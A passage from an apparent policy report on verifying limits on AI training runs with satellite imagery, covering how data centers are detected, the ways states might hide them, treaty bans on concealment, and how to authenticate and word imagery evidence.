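| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | 0.02 K | 2 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six condensers | 0.002 K | 19 months |

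The warming figures assume that cooling units take up 20 square metres per megawatt, appear 10 K warmer than their surroundings, and all sit in one pixel. Landsat's random noise is about 0.1 K, so as sites get smaller, the free thermal archive stops being useful before the optical one does. A 10 MW site may be recognisable as a data center in optical images while its heat is barely detectable.

The last column assumes that the chips run at their theoretical peak speed, so real runs would take two or three times as long. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 19 months to exceed the loosest limit, so its invisibility would matter little, but 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the strictest in six days.

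The 10 MW figure comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centers in satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites it recognised, and the result means little without that number. A program that misses a quarter of large sites could still recognise ten out of ten, and one that misses a tenth could recognise thirty out of thirty. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

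Their estimate for a state that actively hides its data centers is much vaguer. They write that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They also tried to use chip sales to set an upper limit. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to an owner, and they expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw about 1 GW, so this limit excludes very little.

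Public lists of data centers have large gaps even where nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure for November 2025 was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, and says the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. An inspector therefore can't treat a site's absence from the database as a sign that someone hid it.

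Discovering a site late is less of a problem for archived imagery than for live monitoring. If an employee reveals a site's address in 2028, inspectors can still retrieve free images of it from 2026, though there may be few sharp ones.

### Covering the cooling equipment

An operator could put a roof or screens over the cooling units, or choose a design without visible fans, as Amazon does for commercial reasons. An inspector could then no longer count the fans, which is the best way to estimate capacity from images.

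Covering the chillers would not cost much. A cover tends to trap hot air, which the chillers draw back in, and a chiller uses roughly 2 to 3 percent more electricity for each degree that its incoming air warms. If cooling takes 15 MW at a large site and the cover warms the air by five degrees, the operator pays for about 2 MW of extra power.

The hot air still has to leave the building. If it leaves through louvres in the side walls, a satellite directly overhead may record nothing unusual, but a tilted image could show the openings. Analysts usually prefer images taken from straight above, so the tilted ones are worth checking at a site with a suspicious roof. The substation and generators limit how much power the site could draw, and they are harder to cover because high-voltage equipment needs a lot of open space around it.

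Archived imagery is most useful if the operator installed the equipment before covering it. Nobody can remove an earlier image from every archive that holds it, and one sharp image from the weeks before the cover went up would be enough to count the units. Free Sentinel-2 images from those weeks would show that something stood on the pad, but not how many fans it had. A careful operator would build the cover first, and then no image of the units would exist.

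A cover hides less from thermal images than from visible-light ones, because it may move the heat rather than conceal it. When a new structure at Yongbyon seemed to hide the reactor's heat from Landsat, the water at the reactor's discharge point was still warm.

### Posing as another industry

Teague and colleagues think a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building is the easiest to hide, because its equipment arrives in normal shipments, its staff attract no attention, and its construction looks like any other. They add that, once finished, such a site may be easier to detect than one on the seabed.

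A large shed could be enough to disguise a 10 MW data center. The figures on cooling towers suggest that a data center of this size stands out mainly because its building is so small. For a shed of 20,000 square metres, the same towers would be unremarkable. A state could easily afford the shed, which at $1,000 per square metre would add $20 million to the data center's cost of about $380 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

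Steady heat wouldn't identify the site as a data center either, since many factories also run day and night. Cryptocurrency mines are even more similar, because they are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW per mine.

Investigators can, however, check whether a site's activity fits its claimed identity. A paper mill takes in wood and sends out paper, so years of archived images should show log piles and trucks in proportion to the power it uses. A supposed mill that gives off 50 MW of heat but receives almost no raw material needs explaining. A cryptocurrency mine has no such traffic, but Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can verify its output quickly and with near certainty. An owner who claims to run a 75 MW bitcoin mine should be able to show the bitcoins.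 Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether a claimed use makes sense for the organisation, and give the example of a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

These checks reveal that a site is misdescribed. Proving that it trained AI would still require an inspection or someone who worked there.

### Underground sites

Some companies openly run data centers underground. In Norway, Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mine and Green Mountain a former NATO ammunition store, and both use cold fjord water for cooling. The Chinese company Tencent built one in hillside tunnels in Guizhou province. These sites show that the engineering is routine.

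Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the surrounding rock absorbs little of its heat. If the tunnel walls were 20 K warmer than the rock was at the start, each square metre of wall would absorb only about 20 watts on average over 90 days, because rock conducts heat slowly. Absorbing the heat from a 100 MW site would take 5 million square metres of wall, or about 125 kilometres of tunnel ten metres wide and ten metres high. Almost all of the heat therefore has to leave in air or water.

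A site that releases 100 MW of heat by warming air by 20 K has to blow out about 5,000 kilograms of air a second. At 10 metres a second, this would require roughly 440 square metres of exhaust openings. If they faced upward, they would cover about 36 pixels of a HotSat-2 image and could warm a single Landsat pixel by almost 1 K. If an operator spread them over a hillside or turned them sideways, they might not show clearly in either satellite's images. Cooling with fjord or river water would remove the need for these openings.

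Digging is harder to hide. Excavating a hall of 20,000 square metres, eight metres high, produces 160,000 cubic metres of rock, which swells by about half when broken up. Piled ten metres high, it would cover 2.4 hectares, or 240 Sentinel-2 pixels. Dated images of the heaps remain in the free archive even if the contractor later removes the rock. An existing mine avoids this problem because it already has a cavity and heaps. Teague and colleagues list mines among the places where a state could hide a data center, passing off the construction as mining or civil works and generating power off the grid. They say technicians could repair the hardware much more easily there than on the seabed.

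A site that generates its own electricity stays out of the utility's records, but gas turbines stand out in thermal images, as they did at Memphis and Southaven.

Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors underground. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for a search, because someone has to place them near the site, and dampers on the machinery could defeat them. They would help with a past quarter only if they had been in place at the time.

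Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a data center underground or disguising it as something else probably costs more than building one openly and takes more accomplices, each of whom might talk. That seems right, but the argument is about people, so it offers little help to an inspector who has only images.

### Heat shed into water

A data center on a riverbank can shed its heat into the water, leaving no cooling units visible to satellites. Removing 100 MW by warming water 10°C takes 2.4 cubic metres a second, about the flow of a small stream. Warm water floats, so a sharp thermal image on a winter night could show it spreading from the outlet. Once it had mixed completely with a river carrying 200 cubic metres a second, the river would be only about 0.1°C warmer, so archived thermal images are useful only near the outlet.

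Teague and colleagues studied the extreme case, a data center entirely under the sea. They expect a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to draw 150 to 200 MW. It would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. That is far larger than anything built so far. Microsoft's Natick capsule drew 0.24 MW, and a partly submerged Chinese facility off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

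To find out how much such a cluster would warm the surface, they divided its heat by the heat capacity of the water flowing past:

warming = P / (c × v × w × h)

P is the heat in watts, c is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of water (about 4 million joules per degree), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster across the current, and h is the depth of water that the heat mixes into.

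| Setting | Heat | Current | Width | Mixing depth | Surface warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, slow current | 200 MW | 0.17 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 0.3 K |
| Coast, faster current | 200 MW | 0.5 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 0.1 K |
| Calm lake, fully mixed | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 35 m | 0.7 K |
| Calm lake in summer | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 10 m | 2.4 K |

The second row applies their formula to a faster current, and the other rows are their own cases. They treat 0.3 K as the most warming that could go unnoticed, since sea surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 K even in the steadier ocean basins. Coastal currents are usually much faster than 0.17 metres a second, so the cluster would normally be hidden. It would not be hidden in a lake or sheltered inlet, which rules out the places where secret construction might look simplest.

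An inspector might be able to detect warming below the 0.3 K threshold, because that figure describes how much large areas of ocean vary, and an inspector would compare a patch of water with the water beside it in the same image. Averaging many images could reveal a smaller difference if the warm patch stayed in one place, but tides would move it around. In a strong current, the warming is too small for Landsat to detect whichever threshold is right.

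Satellites have detected larger warm plumes, tracking warm water up to 100 kilometres from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant. That plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases roughly twice that as heat. It also discharges the warm water at one point on the surface, while a seabed cluster would spread its heat over hectares at depth.

Building an underwater cluster would be much harder to hide than running it. The pods are pressure vessels, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, in a small number of known shipyards. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables a cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find one that has switched off its transponder.

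Teague and colleagues see timing as the main limit on this method, because a cable laid before an agreement took effect, or laid in the usual way, would not arouse suspicion. Archived data reduces this problem. Sentinel-1 has recorded radar images of the world's coasts since 2014, and companies keep ship-position records, so an inspector could look back for a cable ship near a suspect bay. This would not help if the cable also served a declared wind farm.

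Repairs would bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can recover from many of these, but technicians have to clean or reseat faulty optical links by hand. Instead of sending technicians, an operator could install a lot of spare equipment and accept delays. Teague and colleagues conclude that the project would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than cost, and that an underground or disguised site is more likely.

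Underwater microphones might also detect a data center, because transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the territorial waters of the state under suspicion. It could provide evidence of past activity only if it had recorded during the quarter in dispute.

### Pausing when satellites pass

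Satellite orbits are predictable, and states routinely track each other's satellites. India prepared its May 1998 nuclear tests partly at night and planned around American satellite passes, and the tests surprised the US government. An AI operator could likewise switch its servers off shortly before each pass.

An operator who pauses a training run to hide it would also have to shut down the servers, because idle servers still draw power. Cooling units go cold within minutes, but the oil in a large transformer stays warm for hours.

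Landsat and ECOSTRESS together make about 40 thermal passes over a site in 90 days. A data center that switched off for an hour at each pass would lose 40 of its 2,160 operating hours, or about 2 percent. Six-hour pauses, long enough for the transformers to cool, would lose 11 percent. At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, 100 MW of equipment that lasts four years costs about $74,000 an hour, so the shorter pauses would waste $3 million and the longer ones $18 million. Over a longer run, the loss would grow only in proportion to the run's length. Losses of this size wouldn't stop a government from masking a site this way, though they would annoy a company.

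A longer run increases the chance of a mistake. If cloud spoils half of the 40 passes in a quarter and the operator has a 95 percent chance of hiding the site from each of the other 20, the chance of hiding it from all 20 is 36 percent. Over two quarters, the chance falls to 13 percent.

The operator also has to know about every satellite. SatVu and other companies photograph whatever their customers order, and governments don't publish their satellites' targets. If eight satellites capable of useful thermal images passed daily, one-hour pauses would take up a third of the day, and six-hour pauses would leave no time to run. Pausing would have been much easier in 2024 and 2025, when no company was selling sharp thermal satellite images, than it is now.

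Comparing the utility's power logs with satellite orbits would expose shutdowns timed to the passes. If the site was off for 2 percent of the quarter, the probability that six clear passes all fell within those hours by chance is about one in 16 billion. But a state hiding a site would be unlikely to volunteer the logs.

### False heat

An operator could use load banks, the heaters contractors use to test cooling systems, to mislead inspectors in several ways. A state caught with a hot site could say it was only testing the cooling system. It could heat empty buildings to waste inspectors' time, since they can visit only so many places. It could also heat a finished building before the servers arrived, so that the "before" images inspectors use for comparison already showed a warm site.

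Electricity is the main expense of running a decoy site. At $60 per megawatt-hour, heating a site with 100 MW costs $144,000 a day, or about $2 million for two weeks and $13 million for a quarter. A 10 MW decoy would cost a tenth as much.

An operator can attribute heat to load-bank testing only for a limited time, because commissioning normally takes days or weeks. Two hot images a week apart are consistent with testing, but six spread over eighty days are not. Contractors who rent out load banks also keep invoices that could be checked against the claim. An agreement could require states to announce tests in advance, and an inspector on site would see at once whether the heat came from load banks or servers.

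Ordinary computing at a declared site is a better cover for AI work than heaters, because it also earns money. Scher and Thiergart warn that measurements of a whole data center's power would fail if other work in the same building also used a lot of power, and they suggest an agreement that keeps AI computing in separate buildings. This would also make archived thermal images more useful, because an inspector could compare a building's heat with its declared use. A thermal image of a mixed building can't show how much of the heat comes from AI.

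### Dispersal over many small sites

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips in one place, because they exchange results after every step. If distant sites could share the work, a state could replace one 100 MW data center with a hundred 1 MW ones. Each would look like a hospital's chiller plant and warm a Landsat pixel by 0.02 K, so no single site would look hot from orbit. This would weaken thermal evidence more than any other method of concealment.

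The obstacle to dispersing a training run is the speed of the links between sites. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If each training step takes ten seconds, chips that exchanged the whole model after each step would spend most of their time waiting. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind researchers had cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about 100-fold. In this example, that would reduce the wait to less than a second per step.

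Companies already train across several sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centers at once, though these were large facilities that satellites can easily find. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model, with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents, and reported that its chips were busy between 83 and 96 percent of the time. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a seventeenth of the strictest limit in the proposals. Idle time can therefore be modest for a small model, but it would be a bigger problem for a larger one. A covert project would also have to pay for cooling, security and staff at every site.

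Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the developments that could make verification much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten write that faster chips and more efficient algorithms also reduce the size of the facility needed for a given result.

Using many sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites has a 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 63 percent, and if each has a 3 percent chance, it is 95 percent. These figures assume that discoveries are independent. If a state disguised every site the same way, inspectors might find all of them at once or none.

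Suppose an operation were split across 100 buildings of 1 MW each. One building full of AI chips may break a rule on declaring them, but images of it can't show that it was working with the other 99. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory would still work for detecting AI development split over small clusters. Satellite images could then help date a building that one of those sources had identified.

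### Treaty bans on concealment

Arms-control treaties dealt with a similar problem by making concealment a violation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". An agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day had the same rules, and later treaties kept them.

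Under a treaty rule against deliberate concealment, an AI inspector could prove a violation without showing that a site ran at high load for a quarter, which takes many thermal images and a good deal of inference. Two dated optical images could show that a roof appeared over the cooling units after the treaty took effect, though the inspector would also have to show that the roof was meant to hide something.

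In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether some concealment was deliberate. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had put over missile silos during construction work. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but it reduced their size in 1977. The 1972 treaty's ban on deliberate concealment also did not require changes to existing construction practices. If an AI agreement had the same exception, a company that had always built data centers without visible fans could continue to do so, and a state could adopt that design before signing to qualify for the exception.

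Pausing operations is harder to ban, because an operator can always say the pause was for maintenance. A ban on deliberate concealment also wouldn't clearly cover dispersal, since small data centers are common and legal. An agreement would have to cover both practices explicitly, for example by requiring states to declare shutdowns in advance and to register every building with more than a set number of AI chips.

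For a limited time, the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles let either side ask the other to open the shelter roofs of certain longer-range mobile missiles and display the launchers to the requesting side's satellites. The other side had six hours to comply. An AI agreement could include a similar right. An inspector who doubted that a site was idle could ask the operator to uncover its cooling equipment for the next clear satellite pass, or to run the site at a known load for an hour during which a thermal satellite passed overhead. That image would go into the archive, and the inspector could compare its reading with every earlier one.

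## Proving that an image is genuine and putting it before others

An accused state can challenge whether an image is genuine before it disputes what the image shows. If 95 percent of running sites and 5 percent of idle ones look hot in sharp night-time thermal images, a hot image favors "running" by 19 to 1. Suppose a third state thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the accuser faked the image, and that a forger would always make the site look hot. The chance of a hot image is then 96 percent if the site was running and 24 percent if it was idle, so the image favors "running" by only 4 to 1. A daytime Landsat image that favors "running" by 5 to 1 would carry more weight with that state, because anyone can download it.

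### The file and its history

A picture on a slide proves little, since anyone can alter it or change the caption. Anyone presenting an image as evidence should give skeptics the file that the satellite operator delivered, including its metadata, which records the satellite, the time, the coordinates, the viewing angle and the position of the sun. Metadata can be edited too, so skeptics should also order the same scene directly from the operator.

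Many of the images in the Federation of American Scientists' data-center study come from Google Earth, which is good enough for a public report but doesn't supply the original files. For a formal dispute, an inspector should buy the originals from the company that took them.

A cryptographic hash can show whether an image file has changed between its purchase and the hearing. The hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the inspector publishes the hash on the day of purchase, anyone can later check that the file is the same. The hash can't reveal changes made before that day.

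The inspector also needs a log of who held the file, when, and what they did to it. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, recommends both measures. Sharpening an image or stretching its colors is legitimate if the log records the change and the original stays untouched.

Archives also change their files for legitimate reasons. The US Geological Survey reprocessed the whole Landsat archive in 2020 and later withdrew the old version. Someone who saved a Landsat scene in 2019 and downloads it again today will get a file with a different hash, even though both files come from the same observation. The log should therefore include the processing version.

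### Shadows, weather and a second satellite

The contents of an image, such as shadows, can also support or contradict its stated date. A shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. The table gives the shadow length for a 15-metre wall at Khazna's site in Ajman at 10:30 a.m. solar time.

| Date | Sun's angle | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| April 3 | 61° | 8.5 m |
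| June 10 | 69° | 5.6 m |
| December 10 | 37° | 20 m |

In early April the shadow shortens by about 10 centimetres a day. If the hour is known, an error of one pixel, or half a metre, moves the estimated date by about five days. But the sun is equally high around September 9, and the cycle repeats every year, so shadows alone can't distinguish April 2025 from September 2025 or April 2024. Weather records and the state of nearby fields or building sites can usually show which date is right.

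The best check is an image of the same place from another operator, preferably one based in another country. For a large roof, a Sentinel-2 image is enough.

Fine thermal images are harder to check, because at night there are no shadows and SatVu may be the only company openly selling images at 3.5 metres. An outsider could compare the clouds with a VIIRS image from the same night, or the temperature of a nearby lake with an ECOSTRESS reading, but neither check would show whether someone had altered the cooling units in the image. The units might fill only about 80 pixels in a HotSat-2 image, and a forger could raise those values without leaving a visible trace. The original file from the operator therefore matters more than any inspection of the picture.

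### Forged and misdated images

After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that, it said, showed a Ukrainian missile launcher missing from its base that day. Bellingcat, an investigative group, compared them with dated images in Google Earth and found that the vegetation and bare ground matched June better than mid-July. It later obtained a commercial image from July 17, which didn't match the Russian image either. Bellingcat had also run a software test for traces of editing, but some image-forensics specialists dismissed the test as unreliable, so the comparison with other images was the stronger argument.

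Generative AI has made forgery easier. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" images of a US radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. Researchers traced the picture to a Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain, taken the year before (Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*). AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that the "after" image had buildings missing from the "before" image, and that a Google tool found the hidden watermark that Google's AI leaves in its pictures. A picture without that watermark could still be a fake made with other software.

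Real satellite images showed that the base in Bahrain had been damaged, including the white dome that appears in the fake. An inspector who relied on the forgery would have lost credibility despite being right about the damage.

Comparison with genuine images also exposed a fake of an air base in Kuwait. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found that the real base was far larger and that nothing there matched the layout in the picture. These forgeries were crude, and a government that started from a real image of a data center could make a much more convincing fake.

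PolitiFact also warns against dismissing real images as AI-made, and an accused state has an obvious reason to make that claim. The claim is easy to answer if the image's seller will confirm that the file is genuine.

### Middle East images in 2026

Images can also become unavailable quickly, as they did during the same war. In early March, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Planet then lengthened the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians.

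In April, the US government asked satellite companies to withhold images of the Middle East conflict region indefinitely. AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026) reports that Planet agreed and applied the policy retroactively from March 9. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, said that apparently no earlier restriction had covered so large a region.

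The limits also applied to archived images. Planet's April policy covered images taken up to four weeks earlier. Vantor, which denied acting on a government's orders, said its controls could limit who buys historical images, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Economist, describes a researcher who found on March 6 that images of the Iranian coast he had viewed a day earlier were gone. These reports don't show that either company deleted images.

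Ajman is in the area that Planet restricted. An inspector studying Khazna's site that April could not have bought Planet's images from the previous few weeks. Accounts differ on whether older images were also blocked. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) calls the April policy a total block, but Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026) says, like AFP, that it covered images taken since March 9. If so, the 2025 images of Ajman stayed on sale.

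It is also unclear how long the restrictions lasted. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that Planet had restored its Middle East images. US attacks on Iran resumed two days later, and Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cites a November New York Times report describing limits still in place.

On July 13, at Washington's request, the Council of the EU also ordered a 24-hour delay on free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for a specific zone. The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* describes the zone as the Gulf region. Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026), a Romanian report, places it more precisely along the shipping routes to the Strait of Hormuz. It also quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that the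 program's open-data policy allows limits for security reasons.

A 24-hour delay leaves no gap in the archive and wouldn't hinder an inspector working months later. But it shows that a government can obtain limits on the most dependable free source by asking another government.

*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that The Washington Post, with American images withheld, located 128 satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. The newspaper counted at least 228 damaged buildings or pieces of equipment at 15 American bases and other military sites. An inspector could also check an accuser's sharp images against Sentinel-2, though with ten-metre pixels it would be easier to confirm a burned building than a missing chiller.

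### Ukraine's access in 2025

In March 2025, after President Trump paused aid to Kyiv, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to its portal for commercial images bought by the US government. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the portal serves more than 55 partner nations and that companies remained free to photograph Ukraine. Maxar, now Vantor, said in AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025) that nothing had changed for its other customers.

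The suspension would have cut Ukraine off from both stored and new images in the portal, though other users could still access them. It was also short. The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* reported on March 12, a day after US-Ukrainian talks in Jeddah, that access was back. A treaty party that gets its images through an ally's subscription runs the same risk, and could lose access in the week it needs them.

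### What parties could do in advance

Planet and Vantor are both American, and many of the largest AI data centers are in the United States. In 2026 a request from the US government was enough for Planet to withhold images. A treaty rule against interfering with other states' satellites wouldn't clearly stop a government from asking its own companies to do this, so an AI agreement should explicitly prohibit such requests.

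Buying images before anyone needs them would be cheap. If the parties commissioned one sharp image a month of each of 100 declared sites, at $1,000 an image, they would spend $1.2 million a year. A 25-square-kilometre image at 30-centimetre resolution has about 280 million pixels and takes up less than a gigabyte, so a year's images would fit on a single hard drive.

The parties could deposit the files with a neutral body and publish only their hashes. The hashes reveal nothing about a site, but in a dispute each side could use them to check that the deposited files were the originals. The purchase contracts would need to let that body show the images to every party and to a tribunal, because commercial licences often restrict sharing.

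Buying from sellers in several countries protects against forged images and against a seller withdrawing images from sale. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the areas American companies were withholding, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Owning satellites gives only partial protection. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites, but Kelevitch notes that it made them with a Finnish company, which leaves it exposed to European export controls.

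None of this covers undeclared sites, because nobody knows where to point the satellite. Parties could cover those sites by regularly depositing copies of the free image archives for whole countries.

### How the IAEA uses images

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, treats images mainly as a reason to ask questions. Many states must give it a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building. Its analysts compare these with dated images. If they find a building missing from the map, or steam from a plant that should be closed, the agency can ask for an explanation and then visit.

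North Korea is the best-known example. In 1992, chemical analyses by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the United States showed the agency's board satellite images of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had apparently tried to hide. The board backed a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The images helped persuade the board, but the suspicion came from the chemical analyses, and only an inspection could have established what was buried at the sites.

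Genuine images can also mislead. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite images of an Iraqi munitions depot and said that Iraq had cleared it before an inspection. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, replied that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. An inspector with two thermal images of a data center, one showing it hot and the other cold, would face the same objection.

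### Images before courts

In *Sargsyan v. Azerbaijan* (2015), a refugee complained that he could not return to his home in Gulistan, a village on the front line near Nagorno-Karabakh. The European Court of Human Rights asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to examine archived satellite images of the village from 2002 to 2012. Such images don't show who destroyed a house or dug a trench, and the court weighed the analysis alongside maps, video and the parties' other evidence. Having the court choose the analyst avoids much of the argument over whose expert to believe, and an AI agreement could use the same arrangement.

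Images from secret satellites or aircraft are harder to authenticate because their owners won't explain how they made them. The United States gave the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia aerial images of suspected mass graves near Srebrenica on the condition that it would not have to explain how they were made. Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general, objected at his trial that nobody could say how the images had been made or edited. The judges, who convicted him in 2012, still found the images reliable, with support from witnesses and exhumations. A data center's past load leaves no comparable physical evidence, so a secret thermal image of one would deserve less weight unless records or a second image supported it.

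The accused state often controls the best evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state shut out of another's territory may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that they leave no room for reasonable doubt. A state that has the only power readings for a data center and refuses to share them is in much the same position as Albania was in that case.

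### Wording of confidence

Readers interpret words like "likely" differently, so the parties should agree on a scale before any dispute. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" for 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" for 95 percent or more. The table applies that scale, with three added phrases, to a claim that a site declared idle was running on a given date.

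| Wording | Meaning | What it would need here |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | Nothing contradicts the claim | A finished building with cooling units and a substation |
| "Suggests" | The evidence favors the claim, perhaps weakly | One warm reading from a coarse daytime image |
| "Likely" | 55–75% | A warm reading that earlier images of the empty building don't explain |
| "Highly likely" | 80–90% | A sharp night image, with the original file |
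| "Almost certain" | 95% or more | The same, plus a hot reading from a second operator and no sign of equipment tests |
| "Established" | No reasonable alternative remains | Meter records, an inspection or an admission that agrees with the images |

Suppose an inspector starts with a 20 percent estimate that the site was running. A hot daytime Landsat image, 5 times as likely if the site was running as if it was not, raises that to 56 percent. A sharp night image, 19 times as likely, raises it from 20 to 83 percent. The two together raise it to 96 percent if the site didn't change between them. For a third state that suspects forgery, the sharp image alone gives only 50 percent. An analyst should therefore report doubts about whether an image is genuine separately from doubts about what it shows.

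Images alone can establish some claims. If sharp images from two operators in the same week show a hall without a roof, and the doubter has obtained both files directly, the images establish that the hall held no working servers that week. The phrase "consistent with" needs the most care, because a finished warehouse is also consistent with a data center, and readers tend to take the phrase to mean "probably." Even so, it would have described the second building at Abilene better than Epoch AI's first description, "likely fully operational."

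Each claim needs wording that matches the strength of its evidence. For a site declared idle, with good images from a single night, an inspector might write: "The cooling plant was almost certainly running at 12:10 a.m. on January 14. Its load was likely above 40 MW. The images are consistent with AI training and with other computing, and they don't show how long the plant ran."
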